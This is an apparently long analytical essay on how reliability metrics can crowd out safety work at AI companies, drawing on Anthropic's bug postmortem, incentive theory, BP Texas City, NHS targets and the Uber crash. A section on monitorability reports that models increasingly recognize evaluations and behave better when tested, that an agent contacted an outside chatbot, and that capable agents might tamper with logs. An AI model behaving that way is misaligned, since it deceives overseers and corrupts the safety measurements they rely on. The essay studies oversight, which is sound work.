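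OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show how much can depend on definitions. According to City AM's *ChatGPT*, the company estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, false positives are a bigger difficulty than sampling, because a detector that wrongly flagged seven in 10,000 healthy users would produce a number that size even if nobody was ill. The list of harms that a company tracks also changes. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard baseline tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

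The estimate also does not measure how many of these people the chatbot made worse. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar problem in psychiatry, where antidepressants can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people who are already severely depressed. Likewise, people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. To find out whether the chatbot helped or harmed them, a company would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it, but the company's logs cover only users.

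Much of the harm also happens after the conversation ends. A user who thanks the chatbot for its advice and collapses three days later leaves a transcript that looks like a success. Even car crashes, which leave wrecked cars behind, are underreported by 60%, and injuries by 25%, according to an estimate cited by Kalra and Paddock. Bad advice from a chatbot leaves much less evidence, and a doctor treating the user may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

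### Three bugs at Anthropic

If difficulty of measurement is a large part of the problem, companies should also be slow to notice faults they badly want to fix. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to notice when its Claude models gave worse answers, because worse answers drive customers away. Yet its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks that year before engineers had fixed them all.

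The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected the same people repeatedly. About 30% of those using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

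Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in the compiler (the software that translates a program into chip instructions), sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. The same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next.

The company's public notices broadly match this account. According to one notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog in *Anthropic status* (2025), the first bug ran from 5 August to 4 September and affected "a small percentage" of requests. The quoted text does not mention the 16% peak. The incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), shows that engineers added another model to the list of affected models as late as 12 September.

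If every affected request had counted as a server error on the example service, the alerting rules described earlier would have caught the first bug quickly. Those rules page an engineer after four and a half hours at a steady error rate of 0.8%, and in under six minutes at 16%. The first bug lasted 30 days because the server's metrics counted poor answers as successful requests.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. At first the trouble looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers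 did not immediately connect them to a routine change made that day.

Privacy rules slowed the engineers further. Anthropic limits their access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not simply read the bad answers and work out what had gone wrong. Most users would probably want such limits, but the limits would also slow a search for harmful answers. Engineers can study response times, by contrast, without learning what anyone wrote.

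The case supports the premise that companies measure reliability better than other things, but it weakens the inference that a missed signal must have been crowded out by reliability metrics. An error affecting 0.8% of requests is 8,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million harm, yet the fix took a month even though users were complaining and the company wanted to know. The pursuit of speed did contribute to the compiler bug, because the faulty step was an approximation that engineers had chosen for its speed. Once they understood the fault, they switched to the exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

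Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, but it had a similar problem in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, the last of which it had dealt with by 20 April. InfoQ (2026) points out that neither the company's internal evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product had caught any of them.

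Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's monitoring detected it. Programmers can usually tell when code doesn't work, and they complain. Someone who receives a confident but dangerous answer about medicine may have no reason to complain, so user complaints are a weaker backstop for harm than for ordinary loss of quality.

### Models that recognize tests

Anthropic's bugs behaved the same whether or not anyone was looking for them, but companies can't assume that more capable models will. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Developers commonly have a second model monitor an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

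*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI might become harder. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring relies on as it tested new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), which leaves a monitor less to read.

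Models also recognize tests more often. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better during tests it recognizes, the results will understate the harm it does in normal use. For example, if a model behaves perfectly when it recognizes a test and normally otherwise, and it recognizes half of its tests, they will show half the true rate of harm. If its successor recognizes 80%, they will show a fifth. The measured rate will have fallen by 60%, though users are no safer. Companies can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations, but a low score on a safety test is still harder to interpret than a low error rate, because servers don't time out less often when someone is measuring them.

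So far, misbehaving models have usually left plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the AI evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) observes that agents in recent incidents were still bad at hiding their actions from human reviewers. In one case at OpenAI, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run was stopped two and a half hours after that. The initial response compares well with the response to many outages, and it shows that safety signals can be fast when the behaviour is distinctive and someone has built a monitor for it.

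### Reading every conversation

Successes like this suggest an objection to the sampling arithmetic. If AI models can review every log, nobody needs to settle for 0.1% of them. Cost is no longer prohibitive. At the price given earlier, $2 per million tokens, a model could read all of the example service's conversations for about $60,000 a day, and a model at a tenth of that price could do it for $6,000 a day. The 8 million reviews needed to confirm a doubling would take 19 hours instead of 800 days.

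Companies have started to work this way. IT Brief UK reports that an OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of records of internal coding agents' work in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many because employees had deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and none at the highest level. That is at most one alert for every 10,000 records. At the same rate, the example service would have no more than 1,000 alerts a day, which a handful of people could check. Anthropic has also scanned 481 million transcripts for misbehaviour by its models.

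Full coverage removes the sampling limit only if someone checks the flags. With the monitor that produces 10,000 false flags a day, if real harm doubles, the daily total rises by about ten flags, but the total already varies by about 100 from chance. A company that watched only the total would need about 630 days to confirm the rise, which is not much better than having people read a small sample.

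It is also hard to know what a monitor misses. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging. But a reader commenting on the company's post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, reasonably questioned using employee reports as the test, since employees can only report what they notice. The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, that would show only that it missed fewer than about 10% of such cases, by the rule of three. Planting known examples among the records gives a better estimate, at least for harms that someone has thought of.

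An employer can freely read its own coding agents' records, but customers' conversations are private. A model can scan those conversations without anyone seeing them, but a person has to open the flagged ones to check whether the flags are correct. Rein adds that a monitor is only as trustworthy as the records it reads, and recommends that companies protect their logging systems as critical security infrastructure because a capable agent might tamper with them. Even a perfect reading of the conversation about fasting would not show whether the user went on to fast. To find out, the company would need information from outside its logs, such as a complaint or a hospital record.

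## Why effort and attention follow what is measured

The second premise of the crowding-out argument is that attention and reward follow measurement. A company that can count timeouts but not harmed users can reward engineers for preventing timeouts, but has no comparable way to reward them for preventing harm. Economists have a precise theory of rewards, in which the effect of rewarding reliability on safety depends on whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other. Theories of attention are less precise, but they may fit an AI company better, since an engineer can neglect a warning for a month even when no bonus is at stake.

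### A bonus for one task out of two

The economic theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which set out to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, because a bonus also affects how workers divide their attention among their duties.

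Suppose an engineer at the example service works on both reliability and safety, and the company can measure only reliability. A simple version of the model uses these quantities:

- eᵣ and eₛ are the engineer's efforts on reliability and safety. Zero stands for what the engineer would do without a bonus, so a negative number means less than that.
- pᵣ and pₛ are the values to the company of one more unit of each effort.
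- b is the bonus for each unit of measured reliability.
- σᵣ² is the variance of the random error in that measurement, which might come from an outage at a supplier, and ρ is how strongly the engineer dislikes an unpredictable income.
- k, a number between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on one makes work on the other harder, for example by using up time. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

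The effort costs the engineer ½(eᵣ² + eₛ² + 2k·eᵣ·eₛ). The engineer chooses the efforts that make the bonus minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a slight change in either effort makes no difference, so

b = eᵣ + k·eₛ (for reliability)

0 = eₛ + k·eᵣ (for safety)

There is no bonus in the safety equation, which gives eₛ = −k·eᵣ. Substituting this into the reliability equation gives

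eᵣ = b/(1 − k²) and eₛ = −kb/(1 − k²).

When k is positive, any bonus for reliability reduces safety effort below what the engineer would give without a bonus. The engineer may care about safety as much as before, but time spent on reliability now pays better.

The company should allow for this when it sets the bonus. It gains pᵣ·eᵣ + pₛ·eₛ, but the engineer's pay has to cover the cost of the effort plus ½ρσᵣ²b² for the risk of an unpredictable income. Compared with a fixed salary, the net gain is

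b(pᵣ − k·pₛ)/(1 − k²) − ½b²/(1 − k²) − ½ρσᵣ²b².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus:

b = (pᵣ − k·pₛ)/(1 + ρσᵣ²(1 − k²)).

The best bonus is 0.5/1.15, or 0.43, when both kinds of effort are equally valuable (pᵣ = pₛ = 1), the tasks compete (k = 0.5), and ρσᵣ² is 0.2. It would be 1/1.2, or 0.83, if reliability were the engineer's only task. The table shows the resulting efforts in several cases.

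| Case | Bonus | Reliability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5), best bonus | 0.43 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5), bonus set as if reliability were the only task | 0.83 | 1.11 | −0.56 |
| Tasks do not affect each other (k = 0), best bonus | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Tasks help each other (k = −0.5), best bonus | 1.30 | 1.74 | +0.87 |

A manager who forgot about safety and offered a bonus of 0.83 would lose 84% of the gain from the best bonus. With any bonus above 0.87, the company would do better to pay a fixed salary.

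Even the bonus that is best for the company reduces safety effort by 0.29. The company accepts this because it gains more from the extra reliability than it loses from the reduced safety effort, so crowding out can happen without anyone making a mistake. The value of safety to the company, pₛ, may also be lower than its value to users. If the company values safety half as much as reliability, the best bonus rises to 0.65 and safety effort falls to −0.43.

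If the company values safety twice as much as reliability, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part, and use it to explain home remodelling contracts. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. Such a bonus would encourage builders to skimp on things the owner can't easily measure, such as attention to detail. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom say is because the buyers can specify and monitor quality. An AI company that rewards a team for launching on time is more like the homeowner, unless it can check safety as well as a commercial buyer can check a building.

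A crude measure of safety could still help a lot. Suppose the random errors in the company's safety measure had ten times the variance of those in its reliability measure. With k = 0.5, the best bonuses would be 0.57 for reliability and 0.31 for safety, and safety effort would be 0.04, slightly above the unprompted level. But this assumes the errors are random. If the company rewarded a low count of harmful conversations, reviewers could earn the bonus by searching less carefully.

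The bonus in this model can stand for anything an engineer gains from better figures, such as money, a promotion or a night without being paged.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with evidence about pay in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. According to the theory, chains withhold these rewards so that managers don't neglect things that are valuable but hard to measure, such as the long-term condition of the business. If so, employers sometimes foresee crowding out and hold back bonuses to prevent it. The evidence does not show how much effort workers would shift if the chains paid them differently.

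### Whether reliability and safety compete

The sign of k matters most in the model. If k is negative, rewarding reliability also increases safety, and the crowding-out argument fails. There seems to be no published estimate of k for an AI service, and there are reasons to expect either sign.

Reliability and safety work compete for engineers' limited time. An engineer who spends six hours on an outage, the average at Google, has little of the day left to read flagged conversations. The conflict is more direct when a slow safety filter forces a choice between sending an unchecked answer and letting the request fail.

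However, reliability and safety can improve together. The rollback tools that end an outage can also withdraw a harmful model. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) provides some evidence from an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where a maintenance programme began in 1994, when BP owned the refinery. The average time between pump failures rose from 12 to 58 months, while safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. Repairing breakdowns in a chemical plant is often hazardous, so preventing them also protects workers.

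This is only one site, and the figures come largely from presentations by people involved in the programme. Incident counts can also mislead, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. The link between reliability and safety is probably weaker in an AI service than in a refinery, because a broken pump can injure someone directly, while a chatbot that times out usually just annoys its user.

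Whether reliability work reduces or increases safety work probably also depends on the time period. Within a week, building rollback tools takes hours away from reading transcripts. Over several years, the tools prevent outages and free up time that engineers could spend on safety. Crowding out should therefore be worst in busy weeks, and for safety work that does nothing for uptime, such as reading odd transcripts.

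### Goodhart's law and misdirected rewards

People often use Goodhart's law to explain why targets fail. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In organizations, this usually happens because people game the measure.

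Gaming is different from crowding out, and school tests illustrate both. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve the teacher's own performance rating. The scores no longer measured what the students knew. If a teacher instead gives up creative writing to drill basic skills, the scores may be accurate, but the students miss out on creative writing, which the test doesn't cover.

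An engineer at an AI company could game the availability figure by having the server send an apology whenever the model failed and record the request as a success. An auditor could detect this by comparing the figure with what users received. In a case of crowding out, the auditor would find nothing wrong with the figure, because the service really would be available 99.99% of the time while flagged conversations remained unread.

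A company can reduce gaming by measuring reliability more accurately, but this can make crowding out worse because a more accurate measure justifies a stronger reward. In the model, eliminating all random error from the reliability measure raises the best bonus from 0.43 to 0.50, which lowers safety effort from −0.29 to −0.33.

Management researchers described misdirected effort long before Holmstrom and Milgrom formalized it. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on the harmful side effects of performance measures discusses an employment agency that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they conducted. The interviewers conducted many but spent too little time finding people jobs. Steven Kerr's well-known 1975 article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another includes the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Many of these cases are closer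 to crowding out than to gaming, since the interviews and the research are usually real.

Kerr advised organizations to reward the behaviour they want. This is hard for an AI company, because it can't easily reward people for preventing harm that it can't count.

### Attention and deadlines

Employees can neglect warnings even when they aren't rewarded for uptime. Someone on a fixed salary can still spend the whole day on outages because outages keep interrupting their other work. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that a company's behaviour depends on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. People can consider only a few issues at a time, and their situation largely determines which ones. The company shapes that situation through its meetings, reports, rules and division of work.

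Ocasio gives the example of a committee meeting. Production problems are more prominent when the meeting is held in a factory than at headquarters. The agenda and length of the meeting also affect which issues members discuss and how much effort they put into solutions. Ocasio includes cost accounts and customer surveys among the channels that direct attention.

On-call shifts strongly direct engineers' attention to whatever triggers a page, because a page interrupts them while a user's complaint waits in a queue. A launch review can have a similar effect if its standard agenda includes the error budget but leaves other concerns for someone to raise at the end.

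Ocasio's experimental evidence comes from a study of littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least in places that were clean except for a single piece of litter. Littering also fell when they saw someone else drop litter in a clean place, so they were not simply copying others. Ocasio accepts the explanation that the lone violation drew their attention to the norm against littering. By analogy, managers might respond more strongly to one harmful transcript than to the hundredth in a long queue, though littering in a car park is a very different situation from a launch review.

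The theory has a weakness as evidence for crowding out, because it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Whether managers notice a warning or miss it, one can attribute the result to how prominent the company's channels made it. Ocasio describes the model as a set of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory. The model also doesn't imply that attention always goes to what is measured. For example, a weekly meeting where senior staff read odd transcripts would direct attention to safety without measuring anything.

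Deadlines may direct attention more than numbers do. In 1958 James March and Herbert Simon, whose work Ocasio builds on, proposed that routine work drives out planning. In a later article, reproduced at length in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, Simon compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Everyday work and crises come with deadlines and absorb managers' attention at the expense of longer-term concerns.

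If Simon is right, the second premise needs refining. A chart of response times that nobody has to act on displaces very little safety work. It displaces more when the company attaches an alert to it and requires an answer within minutes. An urgent request from the chief executive could displace safety work just as well, without any measurement. Measurement still matters because it lets a company create deadlines automatically, thousands of times a year if necessary.

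One answer is to assign safety work to separate people. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude from their model that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives for the first. At an AI company, this would mean a safety team whose pay and promotion do not depend on uptime.

Simon gives two reasons why a separate planning unit may not solve the problem, and both seem to apply to a safety team. If its members are good, other departments will keep asking for their advice, and they will end up working to everyone else's deadlines. If the company shields them from these requests, they will have less influence on daily operations, and colleagues who took no part in their work will find it harder to understand or accept. Simon recommends moving some staff between planning and operations, even if this means losing some expertise.

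The two analyses differ because the economic model assumes that each worker's effort adds directly to the company's output. A safety team's report about a dangerous AI model adds nothing unless the people running the launch act on it. Separating the jobs stops them from competing for one person's time, but it makes it harder to get the warning to someone who will use it.

### Why prevention earns no credit

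Repenning and Sterman explain how such neglect can persist even when it harms the company. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as car making, semiconductors and chemicals. In their account, a company's output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process they use. Maintenance and training build capability, but slowly. When output falls short, managers can raise it quickly by pressing people to work harder.

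Part of that improvement comes from neglecting work that sustains later performance. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers need six more hours of productive work from each person per week. People find two of the hours by cutting breaks and other unproductive time, and the other four by skipping training, maintenance and improvement work. The managers see all six hours of extra output but not the skipped work. They conclude that the staff had been slacking and that pressure works, and they overestimate its effect by as much as a factor of three.

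Nothing goes wrong at first, because machines do not break down the moment someone skips their maintenance. When output does fall, months or years later, managers rarely connect it with the earlier pressure. They apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

A 1991 comparison found that the chemical company DuPont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders. Yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost cutting had reduced planned maintenance, and mechanics were spending their time on breakdowns instead.

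DuPont plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance cut their direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Those plants may already have been better managed, so the programme may not explain the whole difference. DuPont's history complicates the idea that reliability crowds out safety, because cost pressure had damaged reliability itself. A push for quick results at an AI company could likewise harm both reliability and safety.

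Repenning and Sterman argue that most organizations reward people who rescue a failing project more than people who prevent the failure. Over time the rescuers rise to senior positions, where they tend to promote others like themselves. One project leader acknowledged having advanced this way.

The problem is worse for safety than for maintenance in one respect, because the results of safety work can be harder to detect. A neglected pump eventually breaks, and the loss appears in the company's own figures. Suppose an engineer at the example service halves the rate of a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, sparing about 1,800 users a year. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations a day would find about two cases that year instead of four, but there would be a 29% chance of finding two or fewer even if the engineer had achieved nothing. A colleague who ends an outage can point to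 a graph that changed within minutes.

### Professional norms

Many engineers would do safety work without reward, because they do not want to hurt anyone. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that research on management control since Kerr's article has focused too much on incentive pay, and that researchers have come to treat measurement and reward as enough to produce the desired behaviour while neglecting the other ways companies influence their staff. The littering experiments suggest that norms are one of these, since nobody paid those people to keep their rubbish.

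Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend the practice that Kerr called folly. They argue that organizations often have to serve contradictory goals and may be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. On this view, an AI company might pay its engineers for uptime, which needs constant routine effort, and rely on their consciences for safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for conscience. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will do some work for a fixed wage. In one version, workers on a fixed wage don't mind how they divide their time, so a manager can get safety work done by asking for it. A bonus for reliability ends this indifference, because every hour spent on safety then costs the worker money. In the numerical example, a conscientious engineer may start from a high level of safety effort, but the 0.43 bonus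 still reduces it by 0.29. An engineer who insists on reading flagged conversations, whatever the bonus, would not fit the model.

The Lima refinery shows how much motivated staff can achieve. An equipment specialist, a maintenance training supervisor and an engineer championed the programme without an order from top management, and 80% of employees eventually took part. Many stayed committed after BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. They were motivated by professional pride and by the chance that better performance would attract a buyer and save their jobs, as it did in 1998.

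But the same refinery shows that knowledge and goodwill may not be enough. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year and reduced pollution. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the staff's belief that they had no time for improvements and could not make a difference.

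Time pressure had a similar effect at a company that spent millions on a better way of developing products. Its engineers had to learn the new process while meeting their existing deadlines, so they cut corners and only appeared to follow it. One engineer, who thought the process was good, said, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it." Managers blamed the engineers' shortcuts on a lack of discipline.

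## Other industries where good figures hid a growing danger

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that employees will shift their effort toward whatever their company rewards, but not how much they will shift in a real workplace. The best evidence for that comes from outside the AI industry. The first example is an oil refinery whose managers were pleased with their safety record.

### The explosion at Texas City

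On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that shortly before the explosion the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control room's display read 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm never went off. The liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, the relief valves opened, and fuel shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors, who were working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

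Six days earlier, the head of the refinery had told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Most of these come from everyday accidents such as falls. Engineers call preventing such accidents personal safety, and preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases process safety.

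An injury rate is a very poor measure of the risk of an explosion. If that risk doubles from 1% to 2% a year, there will still be no explosion in 98 years out of 100, and in those years the injury rate will look the same as before. In BP's version of the rate, a death also counted the same as any other recordable injury.

BP measured process safety at Texas City, but the injury rate was the only safety measure that counted toward the refinery's bonuses in 2003–2004.

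| Measure | Part of the bonus in 2003–2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | Yes | "Best ever" by July 2004 |
| Leaks and other releases from equipment | No | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Share of process-safety repairs and other actions completed | No, dropped in 2003 | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |

Rare harms are hard to count, but Texas City had more than one leak a day. Chance alone would usually move a yearly total of 399 up or down by about 20, so a rise of 208 was far too large to be chance. BP had these numbers but tied no one's pay to them. Attention went to the one safety measure that carried a reward, which suggests that the premise that attention follows measurement needs correcting.

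In 2004, staff reported 48,000 safety observations under a programme to improve workers' behaviour, but few dealt with the equipment or with management's decisions. Three people died at the refinery that year, two of them when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe they were opening. BP still raised the site's bonuses. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees that winter found that workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants attributed this to the fact that injuries counted against managers at once, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch".

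The Baker Panel, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, reached a similar conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Izundu, reporting for the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes its finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel accepted that the improvement in personal safety was real, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. So managers weren't gaming the injury rate, which was a fair measure of injuries, but they were using it to judge process safety as well.

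OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, made much the same mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. The industry has since adopted separate indicators for process safety.

### Budget cuts and the injury rate

Spending cuts, not the injury rate, wore out the pipes at Texas City. Between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, maintenance spending fell by 41%. BP took over in 1999 and told its refineries to cut their costs by a quarter. Texas City came close to that target, partly by reducing maintenance, inspection, training and even fire drills. The central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but managers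 chose a cheaper option.

In late 2004, executives asked for another 25% cut. The head of the refinery objected and won back less than half of it. The refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit, the most in its history.

Cost was also a measured target, and it made up half of the bonus formula, compared with a tenth for safety. If a metric crowded out process safety at Texas City, it is more likely to have been cost.

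BP's Texas City refinery ranked 79th out of 82 American refineries in 2004 on mechanical availability, a standard measure of how much of the time a refinery's equipment is fit to run, so uptime is not a plausible example of a good figure that hid the danger there. BP's own reviews attributed both the unreliable equipment and the danger of a major accident to the same spending cuts. An AI company with excellent uptime and neglected safeguards would differ from Texas City because it would at least be doing its reliability work.

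Managers had also been warned, and to a large extent they decided to accept the danger. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, reported serious concern about a major accident after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Managers read such documents and sometimes acted on them. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003–2004, although much of the increase went on breakdowns.

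Two pieces of evidence do point to the metrics themselves. The first is the fall in completed process-safety actions. The manager responsible for process safety said the completion rate had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula. But this compares one site before and after the change, in years when money was also tight. Staff at Texas City also habitually ticked off tasks they hadn't done, so some of the actions counted in the earlier 95% completion rate may never have been completed.

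The second is a statement by BP's refining vice president for health, safety and environment that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Investigations rarely find evidence this close to showing what would have happened otherwise. If the statement is accurate, a worse injury rate would have brought more scrutiny to the refinery, although nobody can know whether it would have extended to the tower in time.

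That evidence concerns a safety metric, not an operational one such as response time. The equivalent at an AI company might be executives taking a falling count of rude or obscene answers as a sign that the model is also safe in rarer and more serious ways.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Unlike Texas City, England's public health service can be compared with similar organizations that did not have its targets. From 2001, the government gave each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) a published rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times, and managers whose trusts missed them risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but published no star ratings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) treats the difference as a natural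 experiment.

The targets seem to have had a large effect on what they measured. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, while 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long. In English emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The four countries differed in other ways, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap.

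Some of the reported improvement was false. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. At one of these trusts, a chart of response times had a spike just below eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a smooth decline. Official figures for 2002–2003 showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

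One major hospital's eye clinic had a case of crowding out in the strict sense, rather than gaming through falsified times. The clinic had a target for how long new patients waited, but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think this is probably an undercount.

This case meets the test that Texas City only partly meets. New and returning patients needed the same doctors' time, so the clinic could see one group sooner only by making the other wait. If the target had mattered less, more returning patients would have kept their appointments. Faster first appointments may have saved the sight of some new patients, but Bevan and Hood don't estimate how many.

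Meeting a target can also shift harm from one group to another. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some ambulance trusts moved their depots from the countryside into towns. This would let ambulances reach more emergencies within eight minutes, but rural patients would wait longer. Similarly, an AI company could lower its average rate of harmful answers by improving its English-language filters while neglecting the languages in which it has few users.

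Bevan and Hood admit that they do not know how far losses elsewhere offset the gains. Bevan (2009) later answered no to the question in his title, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, arguing that the targets brought real improvements in care. The two positions are compatible. For 40 years before the targets, patients had waited too long, and getting them treated within a year was a substantial benefit, even if some hospitals did it badly.

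### Uber's test car

The closest precedent in deployed AI is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data.

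| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect the woman, but the software does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software concludes that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the software is designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles an hour |

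In the first four seconds, the software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause, which they called action suppression, because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist and they did not want the car to brake violently for false alarms. During the pause, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

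Google's engineers face a similar choice between precision and recall when they decide which errors should page someone. Uber chose precision for both safety and commercial reasons. A former test driver told Business Insider that the car was "scared by foliage" and would slam on the brakes or cross the yellow line into oncoming traffic. A car that brakes hard for shadows can be hit from behind. Suppressing false alarms was defensible provided that something else would catch the real hazards.

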